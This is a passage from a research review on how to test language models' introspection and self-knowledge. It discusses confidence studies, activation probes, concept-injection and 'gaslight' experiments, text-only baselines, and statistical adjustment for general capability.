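Moran and Whiting also tested whether a model's own confidence predicted its success better than the average confidence of all the models. They asked one or two representative models per benchmark about each question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as the model's confidence. Each score below is the chance that confidence is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

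| Benchmark | Model | Model's own confidence | Average confidence of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The group's average was better in six of the seven cases and almost equal in the other. That is a good reason to ask several models for a forecast. It doesn't show that a model's own confidence contains no information specific to that model, because averaging many judgments cancels out individual errors. A stricter test would check whether adding the model's own confidence to the group's average improves the prediction.

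### Why mathematics looked like an exception

On MATH, differences in confidence predicted differences in performance even between equally accurate models. The effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The median value for those pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect.

The prompt asked for a brief explanation before the yes-or-no answer, and the reasoning models often used it to solve the problem. Suppose a model is asked whether it can find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. It can safely answer "yes" if it works out that the remainders for powers of 7 repeat as 2, 4, 3, 1, which gives the answer 1, and it can answer "no" if it gets stuck. The other model has to judge from how hard the problem looks, so the difference in the two models' confidence will reflect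 the first model's attempt.

Moran and Whiting detected such attempts by looking for features such as calculations, numbered steps and long replies. They had no independently labeled examples to test the detector against, but they checked a sample of its decisions by hand, and the difference between the two kinds of model was large.

They also take the lack of an effect between two reasoning models as a sign that both were computing. That argument is less convincing, because if each model tries the problem and reports the outcome, their confidence should still differ when one succeeds and the other fails. The effect may instead have been hard to detect because strong models rarely differ on these problems.

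A model that solves a problem before judging its confidence gets correct information about itself. But a developer could get the same information by running the model on the problem, so this isn't the advance knowledge that Moran and Whiting were testing for. Binder and colleagues avoided this by forbidding written reasoning. Asking for the yes-or-no answer before the explanation would also help with models that don't reason privately before responding.

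### Restricting the test to disputed questions

A model's internal activity might contain information about its chances of success that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. *Masked by Consensus* looks for this information with classifiers, simple programs that learn to predict from the activity whether the model will answer a question correctly. The researchers recorded the activity after the model had read the question but before it answered. They also trained classifiers to predict the same model's success from a different model's activity on the same question. If the model's own activity gives better predictions, it contains information about the model's success that the other model's activity lacks.

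The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and a further check added the larger Qwen-3-32B. Three datasets tested factual knowledge (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). When the researchers scored all the questions together, most of the models showed no self-advantage. Gemma showed one on factual questions, but its activity also predicted the other models' success best, so that activity may just have contained better information about the questions.

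This agrees with Xiao and colleagues, who also scored all their questions together and found no self-advantage in predicting correctness. But the models in *Masked by Consensus* were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, and agreement this high can hide a self-advantage.

Suppose each model's activity contains a signal that correctly indicates its own success on 70% of questions. The outside model's signal would correctly predict the target's success on 70% of the questions where the models' results agree, but on only 30% of those where they differ. If the results agree on 80% of questions, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. The target's own signal is 40 points more accurate on the questions where the results differ, but only 8 points more accurate overall, and the outside model could make up those 8 points by being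 slightly better at recognizing hard questions.

The researchers therefore scored the classifiers again on only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly, but still trained them on all the questions. If they had trained only on those questions, a classifier could have succeeded by predicting whether the outside model would be right and giving the opposite answer for the target.

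The table shows how much higher each model's own activity scored than the best outside model's. The scores use the same scale as the confidence scores above, where guessing gives 0.5. These figures come from the check that included Qwen-3-32B.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disputed | MATH, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
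| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

On disputed questions, all four models had a significant self-advantage on both of these factual datasets, but only Llama had one on Mintaka. None had an advantage on disputed MATH questions. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. This would make sense if it reflected whether the model was retrieving the right fact. Models differ in which facts they have memorized, but the difficulty of a math problem may depend mostly on its structure, which any model can read.

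Harder questions might change a model's internal activity in ways that favor its own classifier, even if that activity contains no private information. *Masked by Consensus* replies that extra difficulty should harm all the classifiers equally, but the classifiers using outside models lost more accuracy on disputed questions. The arithmetic above suggests another reason for this loss. A classifier that relies on signs of the outside model's success will be misled whenever the two models' results differ. This explanation requires the outside model's activity to contain information about its own success, so it would also be evidence that models have such information.

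The restriction exaggerates the size of the advantage, as the jump from 8 to 40 points shows. Even so, the measured advantages are small. The reported figures imply that a classifier reading Gemma's own activity scored only about 0.53 on the disputed TriviaQA questions, barely better than guessing, compared with about 0.75 on all TriviaQA questions. A signal this weak could easily be lost in a yes-or-no answer, so *Masked by Consensus* is compatible with Moran and Whiting's failure to find specific knowledge in what models say. The paper also doesn't show that the models can use this information, because separate classifiers read it from the models' activity.

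Restricting a test this way requires enough disputed questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models with over 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro gave different answers to 16% to 38% of its questions. Fewer of these questions would count as disputed, since two models can give different answers that are both wrong. In *Masked by Consensus*, each pair of models disagreed on 1,588 to 2,320 of the 10,000 TriviaQA questions, but on only 142 to 216 of the 1,000 in GSM1K.

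### Privileged access in Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models have privileged access to their own behavior without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks. In these tasks, a model predicts a particular word of its answer to a question, forecasts what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length, identifies which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote, and writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a word. The researchers told the models to predict without written reasoning.

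They then had the models do the same tasks for one another. On average, a model predicted itself better than the other models predicted it, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021). It isn't entirely clear which models this comparison included. The text describes an average over all the others, while the main chart's caption describes an average over the best-scoring ones, which would be harder to beat.

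If every model serves as both predictor and target, differences in skill cancel out, as they do in the two-way comparison. Naphade and colleagues also adjusted for these differences directly. They arranged the scores in a grid, with a row for each target and a column for each predictor, and took logarithms. They then subtracted the row and column averages from each logarithm and added back the grid's overall average. The result is specific to each pairing of predictor and target.

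However, how similar two models are also depends on which models are paired, and Naphade and colleagues did not control for this. In the clue-writing task, similarity could fully explain a self-advantage. Suppose one model associates "harbor" with ships and another associates it with Pearl Harbor. If each writes the clues that come to it most readily, a copy with the same associations will guess the word more easily than a different model will, even if no model has any knowledge of how it guesses.

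The choice of tasks may have made this problem worse. Naphade and colleagues wanted questions that different models answer differently, so that a model couldn't succeed by giving a standard response. This was a sensible way to keep shared answers from hiding a self-advantage, but the more the models differ, the more a model gains from assuming that the target would answer as it does.

Their strongest evidence against such a simple strategy comes from the ethical dilemmas. GPT-5.2's forecasts of what it would decide after reasoning were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate decisions were, so it was not just reporting its first reaction. But the forecasting prompt told the model that it would soon reason step by step, which may have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that asking for a forecast spread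 the model's attention over more of the text, and they suggest this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. A broader analysis would help a model predict any careful reasoner, including a different model.

Introspect-Bench could provide a better test with few changes, because its models include three versions of Gemini Flash and both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If similarity explains the self-advantage, these related models should predict one another better than unrelated models do. The researchers could measure how similar each pair's answers are and control for it, as Song and colleagues did. Only a self-advantage that remained after this adjustment would be good evidence of privileged access.

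## Predictors that see only the text

The comparison predictors so far have been other language models, or classifiers that take internal activity as input. A simple program that takes only the model's input text needs less compute. If the program predicts a fact about the model as accurately as the model reports it, the model could also have got its answers from the text, so the model's accuracy is not evidence that it drew on anything internal.

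Suppose a model is asked whether it processed each question in an unusual way, and 75% of its answers are correct. A program that answers "yes" only to questions longer than 30 words is also right 75% of the time. The model may have detected something about its own processing, or it may have responded to question length.

A model computes its internal activity from the text, so facts about that activity aren't available only to the model. Anyone with a copy of its weights and enough computing power could work out every number inside it. Singh and colleagues propose a formal condition requiring that the text contain little information about a fact and the internal activity contain a lot. This condition can't be taken literally, because the text determines the activity. It is more useful to ask how much a limited predictor can recover, which is why Song and colleagues compare self-reports only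 with methods that use no more computation.

### Labels computed from a model's own activity

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a live reading of their brain activity and try to change it. They showed Llama and Qwen models first-person descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct from the ETHICS dataset. Each sentence came with a label, 0 or 1, computed from the model's activity as it processed the sentence. After a series of examples, the model had to label a new sentence.

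To compute a label, the researchers averaged the activity over the sentence, took a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, and gave high sums one label and low sums the other. They call each set of weights a direction. One direction came from a classifier trained to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct. The others were the directions along which activity varied most from sentence to sentence.

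Llama-3.1-8B improved with more examples and did best on the morality direction. Li and colleagues concluded that the model could monitor part of its internal activity. But the morality labels mostly separate moral sentences from immoral ones, such as a sentence about telling a crying baby "I love you" from one about telling her "I hate you". A model could learn to sort these sentences by morality, just as it would if a person had written the labels.

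To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ETHICS labels at random before training the classifier that defines the direction. The resulting direction gave new labels that still described the model's activity but had nothing to do with morality. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B had scored well above chance on the original labels, but on the new ones their accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common label.

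The drop is consistent with the models having sorted by morality, but an arbitrary direction may also be harder to learn. Llama-3.1-8B's activity at each word consists of 4,096 numbers, and the models saw at most 499 examples. Even a program that read the activity directly might not find the direction from so few. A tester could train such a program on the same examples, and the model's failure would be informative only if the program succeeded. A related problem was that the 900 sentences used to define the direction were too few to determine it uniquely, so Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with enough sentences and got the same result.

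Singh and colleagues trained simple text-only classifiers for the directions of greatest variation. Before a model does any other processing, it looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word piece. The researchers averaged the embeddings in each sentence, which preserves information about which words occur but not their order. They trained the classifiers on 100 to 400 of these averages to predict the labels computed from later layers. For the direction of greatest variation, the classifiers typically matched or beat the Llama models' accuracy with the same number of examples. The models could therefore have succeeded using only information about which words the sentences contained.

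### Labels for competing answers

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when the prompt contradicts something the model has learned. For example, a prompt might contain the claim, attributed to an encyclopedia, that the capital of France is New York, followed by a question about what the capital is.

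As the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal state at each word and layer. They inserted each state in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the model then mentioned a given answer, such as Paris. The Belief Dominance of an answer is the share of states that lead the model to mention it. If 1,200 of 4,000 states lead it to mention Paris, the Belief Dominance of Paris is 0.3.

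Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted these values into three groups, showed each model 30 labeled examples, and asked it to predict the group for new cases. Models often did better than chance, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models had some access to their own internal states.

Singh and colleagues trained two classifiers, each on the embeddings of just two names. One received the subject and the false answer (France and New York), and the other received the true and false answers (Paris and New York). Neither received the rest of the prompt, including who had made the false claim. The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of examples from each group, where guessing would score 33%.

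| Model and answer | Model's own prediction | Classifier with subject and false answer | Classifier with true and false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

The classifiers were also ahead by 1 to 9 percentage points in every case on a test set with the groups' natural proportions. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers detected how common the names are, because earlier research links name frequency to how well models recall facts and how readily they follow a prompt that contradicts those facts.

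The table shows that two names contain enough information to produce the models' scores. It can't show that the models knew less than an outsider with the same evidence, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the false answer inside the model. The model then predicted higher dominance for the false answer and lower dominance for the true one. A text-only predictor can't reproduce this shift, because the text hadn't changed. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may calculate its prediction from its internal representations of the two answers. Strengthening one of them would then change the prediction even if the model wasn't monitoring its own state.

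### When the prompt makes the model's state unusual

In concept injection, the prompt is the same whether or not the experimenters inject a concept, so a text-only predictor can do no better than chance. Singh and colleagues accept this, but they question whether a model that reports an injection has detected a change specifically to its internal activity or has only noticed that something is odd. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires that the report be correct and that the model have internally registered the fact about its own state by the time it makes the report.

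Singh and colleagues therefore added what they call a gaslight condition. They injected nothing, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi and that everything it wanted to say was related to that concept. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that the experimenters had injected a thought or that they had not. The table shows how often three models reported an injection.

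| Model | Nothing unusual | Concept injected | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after a gaslight prompt as after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B detected real injections but also reported injections after some gaslight prompts. These mistakes are hard to interpret because neither of the two available answers described what had happened. A model told that it can't stop thinking about sushi might reasonably choose "injected thought" as the closer one.

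A second version added the missing option, that the experimenters had manipulated the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and chose "injected thought" disproportionately often, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably tell an injection from a gaslight prompt.

Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better with a more conversational prompt. It reported an injection in 40.2% of trials with a real injection, 17.3% of gaslight trials and 11.7% of ordinary trials. Much of this difference arose because it was more likely to report any kind of manipulation after a real injection. When it reported manipulation, it chose "injected thought" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after a gaslight prompt. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, although it may be a weak sign that the model can tell the two apart. Its answers also varied widely from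 concept to concept.

The layer where they injected the concept may have made the task harder. They tried ten layers of Llama-3.1-70B and reported results for the one that gave the most accurate answers, which in the main experiment was layer 2 of 80. Injecting a concept this early may be much like adding a word to the prompt, which could explain both why the model noticed the injection and why it confused the injection with a manipulated prompt.

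### Judging a model's temperature

Song and colleagues designed their temperature experiments in response to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who counted a model's correct report of its temperature as introspection if the temperature helped cause the report. In the first experiment, the reports depended mainly on the style of sentence requested and partly on its subject. Three of the four models reported "high" more often after writing about imaginary creatures than after writing about elephants.

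Temperature changes the probabilities that a model has calculated for the next word. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks them at those rates. At 0.5 the rates become about 94% and 6%, and at 2 about 67% and 33%. Because this happens after the model has finished calculating, the setting can affect its later activity only through the words the software picks. A model might still detect a high temperature from words in its text to which it had given low probabilities. A different model would identify those words less accurately.

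In the second experiment, Song and colleagues used sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared three judges of each sentence:

- the model that had just written it, in the same conversation
- the same model in a new conversation, given only the sentence and a description of the request
- each of the other models, given the same information

The second judge helps separate the effect of being the same model from that of having just written the sentence. The writers showed no advantage, but none of the judges beat chance. A single short sentence may contain too little information for any reader to infer the temperature. A tester could check this by training a classifier on many sentences with known temperatures.

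### Keeping the target out of the text

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, use the idea of a text-only observer to define strict privileged access. A model has this kind of access to a quantity if two conditions hold:

1. An observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity.
2. The model can access it because its internal states encode it.

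They used this definition to test whether models can control their internal activity. Li and colleagues had reported that models can. When asked to imitate sentences with a particular label, a model wrote sentences that moved its activity in the right direction. But it could do this just by writing about kindness or cruelty. In another version of the test, Li and colleagues replaced the model's output with a fixed sentence. Aoki and colleagues argue that even then, the activity could reflect the sentence the model had been about to write.

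In their own test, the model had to repeat a given sentence in every reply while trying to maximize a score from 0 to 100, which a classifier calculated from the model's activity. The model saw only the score and had 50 turns to find out what raised it. In sessions about sentiment, for example, some scores rose with activity associated with positive text, some rose with activity associated with negative text, and some were random.

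For the sentiment sentences, middle-layer activity became more positive over time under all three kinds of score, so a rise alone was not evidence of control. Aoki and colleagues therefore compared the final turns of sessions that rewarded opposite directions. They tested four models on sentiment, morality and truth, at five layers, using both the activity and the model's own judgment of the sentence. This gave 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 120 comparisons.

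Of these, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but all the effects were small. The results were also inconsistent, with 24 significant differences out of 40 for sentiment but only 8 out of 40 for truth. Qwen3-8B had 19 out of 30, and the larger Qwen3-32B had 6. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models lacked reliable control.

Still, 45 is far more than chance should produce, because the researchers had corrected for the number of tests. The scores might explain some of these differences. If the classifier rates the activity as 70% positive, the model receives a score of 70 in one kind of session and 30 in the other. A series of high scores may act like praise and make the activity more positive without any deliberate control. That would also fit the larger number of significant results for sentiment. A tester could check this by replaying one session's scores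 in another, where they would have no connection to the model's current activity.

Aoki and colleagues point out that failing their test doesn't rule out the ability. A model might also have access to a quantity without being able to change it.

### Whether the model used its internal state

If a text-only predictor matches a model, the model didn't need access to its internal state, but it may have used that access anyway. The same problem arose in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Programs that see only the second sentence can often answer correctly because its wording contains accidental clues. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), researchers took examples that such a program got right and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. Models that saw the full text could follow the change despite the misleading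 clues.

The equivalent test for self-reports is to change the internal state while keeping the text the same. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B to report internal signals such as a neuron's activation, which measures how strongly that small unit of the network responds to a word. On ordinary text, the reports correlated highly with the true values. The researchers then replaced the neuron's activation with a different number. For neurons in late layers, the reports were unrelated to the new number unless the word was at the end of the text. The model had learned to predict the activation from other clues. For some neurons in the second layer, the reports did follow the new number, with correlations as high as 0.86.

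Tang and colleagues then included replaced activations in training. The new reports followed the replaced values much more closely, with the largest improvements in the middle layers. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. A model can therefore learn to use its internal state, but high accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show that it has learned to do so.

### How strong the text-only predictor has to be

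If a model does better than a text-only predictor, the predictor may just be too weak. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from the same kind of sentence test. In several training examples, the first sentence mentions a camera, the second mentions a crying child, and the correct answer is that they contradict each other. A program that sees only the second sentence can't learn this pattern, but a program that sees both can use it without understanding either sentence.

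The averaged embeddings in Singh and colleagues' experiment have a similar weakness. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average, so a classifier can't tell them apart. If Llama had beaten the classifier, its advantage might have come from word order rather than from access to its own activity.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes that a model should have to beat the best of three text-only observers: another copy of the same model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on the visible outputs. Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The main experiments used only the first and weakest observer. This didn't affect the conclusion, because the models did no better than chance. In the largest set of trials, they scored about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Ferrara notes that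 a positive result would have required all three.

Classifiers that read the activity of two of these models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the information was present even though the models didn't report it.

A tester can also use outside predictors that aren't based on the text, such as the group's average confidence in Moran and Whiting's study, or adjust statistically for surface cues, as Ackerman does in the Delegate Game.

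## Statistical control for general ability and question difficulty

When a test's design can't rule out an alternative explanation, a tester can try to remove its influence afterward with statistics. Which influence to remove depends on the comparison. Across models, general capability can make verbal and behavioral scores correlate, but question difficulty can't, because every model answers the same questions. Within one model, general capability can't explain why the model declines the questions it would get wrong, because it is the same for every question. But the model may be declining questions that would look hard to anyone.

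### Partial correlation across models

Suppose that across a group of models, verbal and behavioral scores correlate at 0.70, and each correlates at 0.80 with a score for general capability. Write VB for the correlation between verbal and behavioral scores, VC for the correlation between verbal scores and capability, and BC for the correlation between behavioral scores and capability. The partial correlation is:

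(VB − VC × BC) / √[(1 − VC²) × (1 − BC²)]

The product VC × BC is the correlation that capability would produce by itself. Here it is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which leaves 0.06 of the original 0.70. Dividing by the square root puts this remainder back on the usual scale from −1 to 1, by comparing it with the variation that capability doesn't explain:

(0.70 − 0.64) / √(0.36 × 0.36) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

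Capability can therefore account for most of the connection.

The formula removes only the part of a relationship that follows a straight line. On an easy paired test, both scores may rise quickly with capability and then level off near 100%. A straight line will then predict scores that are too high for the weakest and strongest models and too low for those in between. These errors are similar for both scores, so the scores will still look related after the correction. The spacing of the capability scale adds to the problem, because modeling assumptions determine the intervals on such scales, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues. Using the models' ranks instead of their scores helps with both problems.

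### Errors in the capability score

No benchmark measures general capability perfectly. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from what it is meant to measure; the rest is error. Even after controlling for scores on a fairly reliable benchmark, a spurious correlation can remain.

Suppose models have no self-knowledge, and general capability alone produces the correlation of 0.70 by affecting both scores equally. Each score then correlates with true capability at √0.70, or about 0.84. A benchmark with a reliability of 0.8 correlates with true capability at √0.8, or about 0.89, so each score correlates with the benchmark at only 0.84 × 0.89 ≈ 0.75. The partial correlation controlling for the benchmark is then (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.32, although it would be zero if we could control for true capability.

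| Reliability of the capability score | False partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 |

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the general problem with 120 simulated summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths correlated at 0.49, only because hot weather increased both. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they found a false connection 92% of the time.

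Testing more models makes this mistake more likely, because a larger sample measures the false correlation more precisely. A false partial correlation of 0.32 would be statistically significant in about a quarter of studies with 20 models and about 90% of studies with 100.

Westfall and Yarkoni also criticize the argument that two traits must be distinct because each predicts an outcome after adjusting for the other. Self-knowledge scores and benchmark scores could both help predict which models behave differently during tests and still be noisy measures of a single ability. In one of their examples, with 300 data points and a reliability of 0.8 for both measures, this argument leads to the wrong conclusion more than 65% of the time.

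Their remedy is a statistical model that represents the true trait separately from its measurements and estimates the measurement error from several measurements of the same trait. A tester with only one measurement can try a range of assumed reliabilities. In the first example, this means dividing the 0.64 by the reliability wherever it appears. The partial correlation then falls from 0.17 to 0.08 if the capability score's reliability is 0.95, and to zero if the reliability is about 0.91.

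### How researchers score general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a general capability score to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, and used it as each model's capability score. It captured about 70% of the variation in the benchmark scores.

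About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Models' ranks on the capability score correlated at 0.82 with their ranks on a test of recognizing moral considerations and at 0.81 with those on a test of avoiding common misconceptions. Resistance to sycophancy tended to be lower in more capable models (−0.67). Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more closely than tests of models' tendencies do.

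A paired test could show the same contrast, and adjusting for capability would then strengthen the correlation between its two halves. For example, if verbal scores correlate with capability at 0.60, behavioral scores correlate with it at −0.60, and the two scores are uncorrelated, their partial correlation controlling for capability is 0.36 / 0.64 ≈ 0.56.

Calibration is a kind of self-knowledge that measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has zero calibration error, and so does one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome of each answer, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. Across the chat models in one comparison, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy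 at 0.955, while lower calibration error correlated with it at only 0.20. A measure that doesn't include accuracy therefore needs much less adjustment for general ability.

The study's capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, which also gives a rough idea of how reliable benchmarks are. If general capability were all they had in common and each measured it equally well, a single benchmark would have a reliability of 0.675, and the average of 12 would have one of about 0.96. In the earlier example where capability explains everything, adjusting for one benchmark would leave a false partial correlation of 0.43, while adjusting for the average of 12 would leave 0.08.

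### Keeping up with stronger models

The benchmarks from 2024 are a poor basis for comparing current models, because strong models score close to 100% on many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Their equation is:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

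Benchmarks stop being useful for comparing models when they become too easy. Suppose two models have capabilities of 4 and 5, which is about the gap that Ho and colleagues estimated between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, they would score 98.2% and 99.3%, and a few faulty questions could reverse their order. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 4.5 and the same slope, they would score 37.8% and 62.2%.

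Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models didn't all have to take the same tests, because overlapping results link the benchmarks. For instance, if two models have each taken a different hard test, the scores of other models that took both can show which test is harder.

The research group Epoch AI uses this approach in its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the index now also uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model. A tester can use these ranges to estimate reliability.

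A capability index that works well for comparing many generations of models may be a poor control in a study of the latest ones, because measurement error makes up more of the variation when scores are close together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. If that is a 90% interval, like those in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the standard error is about 2 points. If every model has an error of this size, then in a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, error makes up 2² / 10² = 4% of the variation, so the reliability is 0.96. In a group of leading models with a standard deviation of 3 points, error makes up 2² / 3², or 44%, and the reliability is 0.56.

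Errors also tend to be larger for the strongest models. In a simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on a hard mathematics benchmark locates a language model on the index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4 points. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

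Some errors in capability scores affect whole groups of models. Epoch AI notes that developers can optimize for benchmarks, and that developers of open models may do so more aggressively. If this inflates open models' capability scores, these models will do worse than their scores predict on both halves of a paired test. The two halves will then correlate after adjustment for capability, even if neither measures self-knowledge.

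Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it doesn't require benchmarks. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and act as assistants. Adjusting for pretraining loss would therefore not account for reasoning and instruction-following skills that help with paired tests. Developers also seldom publish the figures, so this adjustment is rarely possible.

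### Whether one score is enough

A single score can miss skills that matter for a paired test. Ho and colleagues found that their equation predicted scores well on most benchmarks, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Gemini models showed the reverse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzed similar data and found that one general dimension captured about half the variation. The next dimension, which was only borderline significant, separated models that are good at acting as agents from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were from OpenAI.

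Researchers don't agree on how many dimensions of ability there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilić (2023) found one. The number depends partly on which models and tests a study includes. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model, and a tester could adjust for all of them. For a paired test, though, the most important addition would probably be a score for following unusual instructions, since the benchmarks behind general scores emphasize mathematics and reasoning.

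### How much 20 models can show

Studies of self-knowledge often cover only about 20 models. To calculate the uncertainty, statisticians convert a correlation *r* to Fisher's z scale, on which the error is about the same size for weak and strong correlations:

z = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

With *n* models and one control variable, the standard error on Fisher's *z* scale is 1 / √(*n* − 4), which is 0.25 for 20 models. The partial correlation of 0.17 is also about 0.17 on this scale, with a 95% margin of ±1.96 × 0.25 = ±0.49. Converting back gives an interval from −0.31 to 0.58. The data are compatible with no connection, a fairly strong one, or a moderate one in the opposite direction.

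With 20 models, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero. An estimate of 0.17 would need about 140 models to be significant. Small samples also make null results uncertain, including the lack of a link between self scores and overall ability in Ackerman's room game.

The calculation treats each model as an independent data point, but models from one developer share training data and methods. If 20 models came from four families and models within each family behaved identically, the study would have only four independent data points. The expression under the square root would then be zero, and the data would provide no information about the partial correlation. If the 20 models carried as much information as 10 independent ones, the interval around 0.17 would run from −0.56 to 0.75.

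Scores on two skills can be correlated across models even after adjusting for general capability, because models from the same developer share training methods. Suppose one developer trains its models to describe themselves accurately and also to follow odd instructions precisely. Its models will do better on both halves of a paired test than their capability predicts, even if neither skill affects the other. A tester can check whether the correlation holds within model families, and whether it remains when each family is left out in turn.

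### When adjustment removes self-knowledge

More capable models may also know more about themselves, since they remember more of their training text and draw better conclusions from it. If so, adjusting for capability removes some of the self-knowledge the tester wants to measure.

If self-knowledge produces the entire correlation of 0.70 between verbal and behavioral scores, and self-knowledge correlates with capability at 0.90, then each score correlates with capability at about 0.75. Controlling for capability would then reduce the correlation between the two scores from 0.70 to 0.31, even if capability were measured perfectly.

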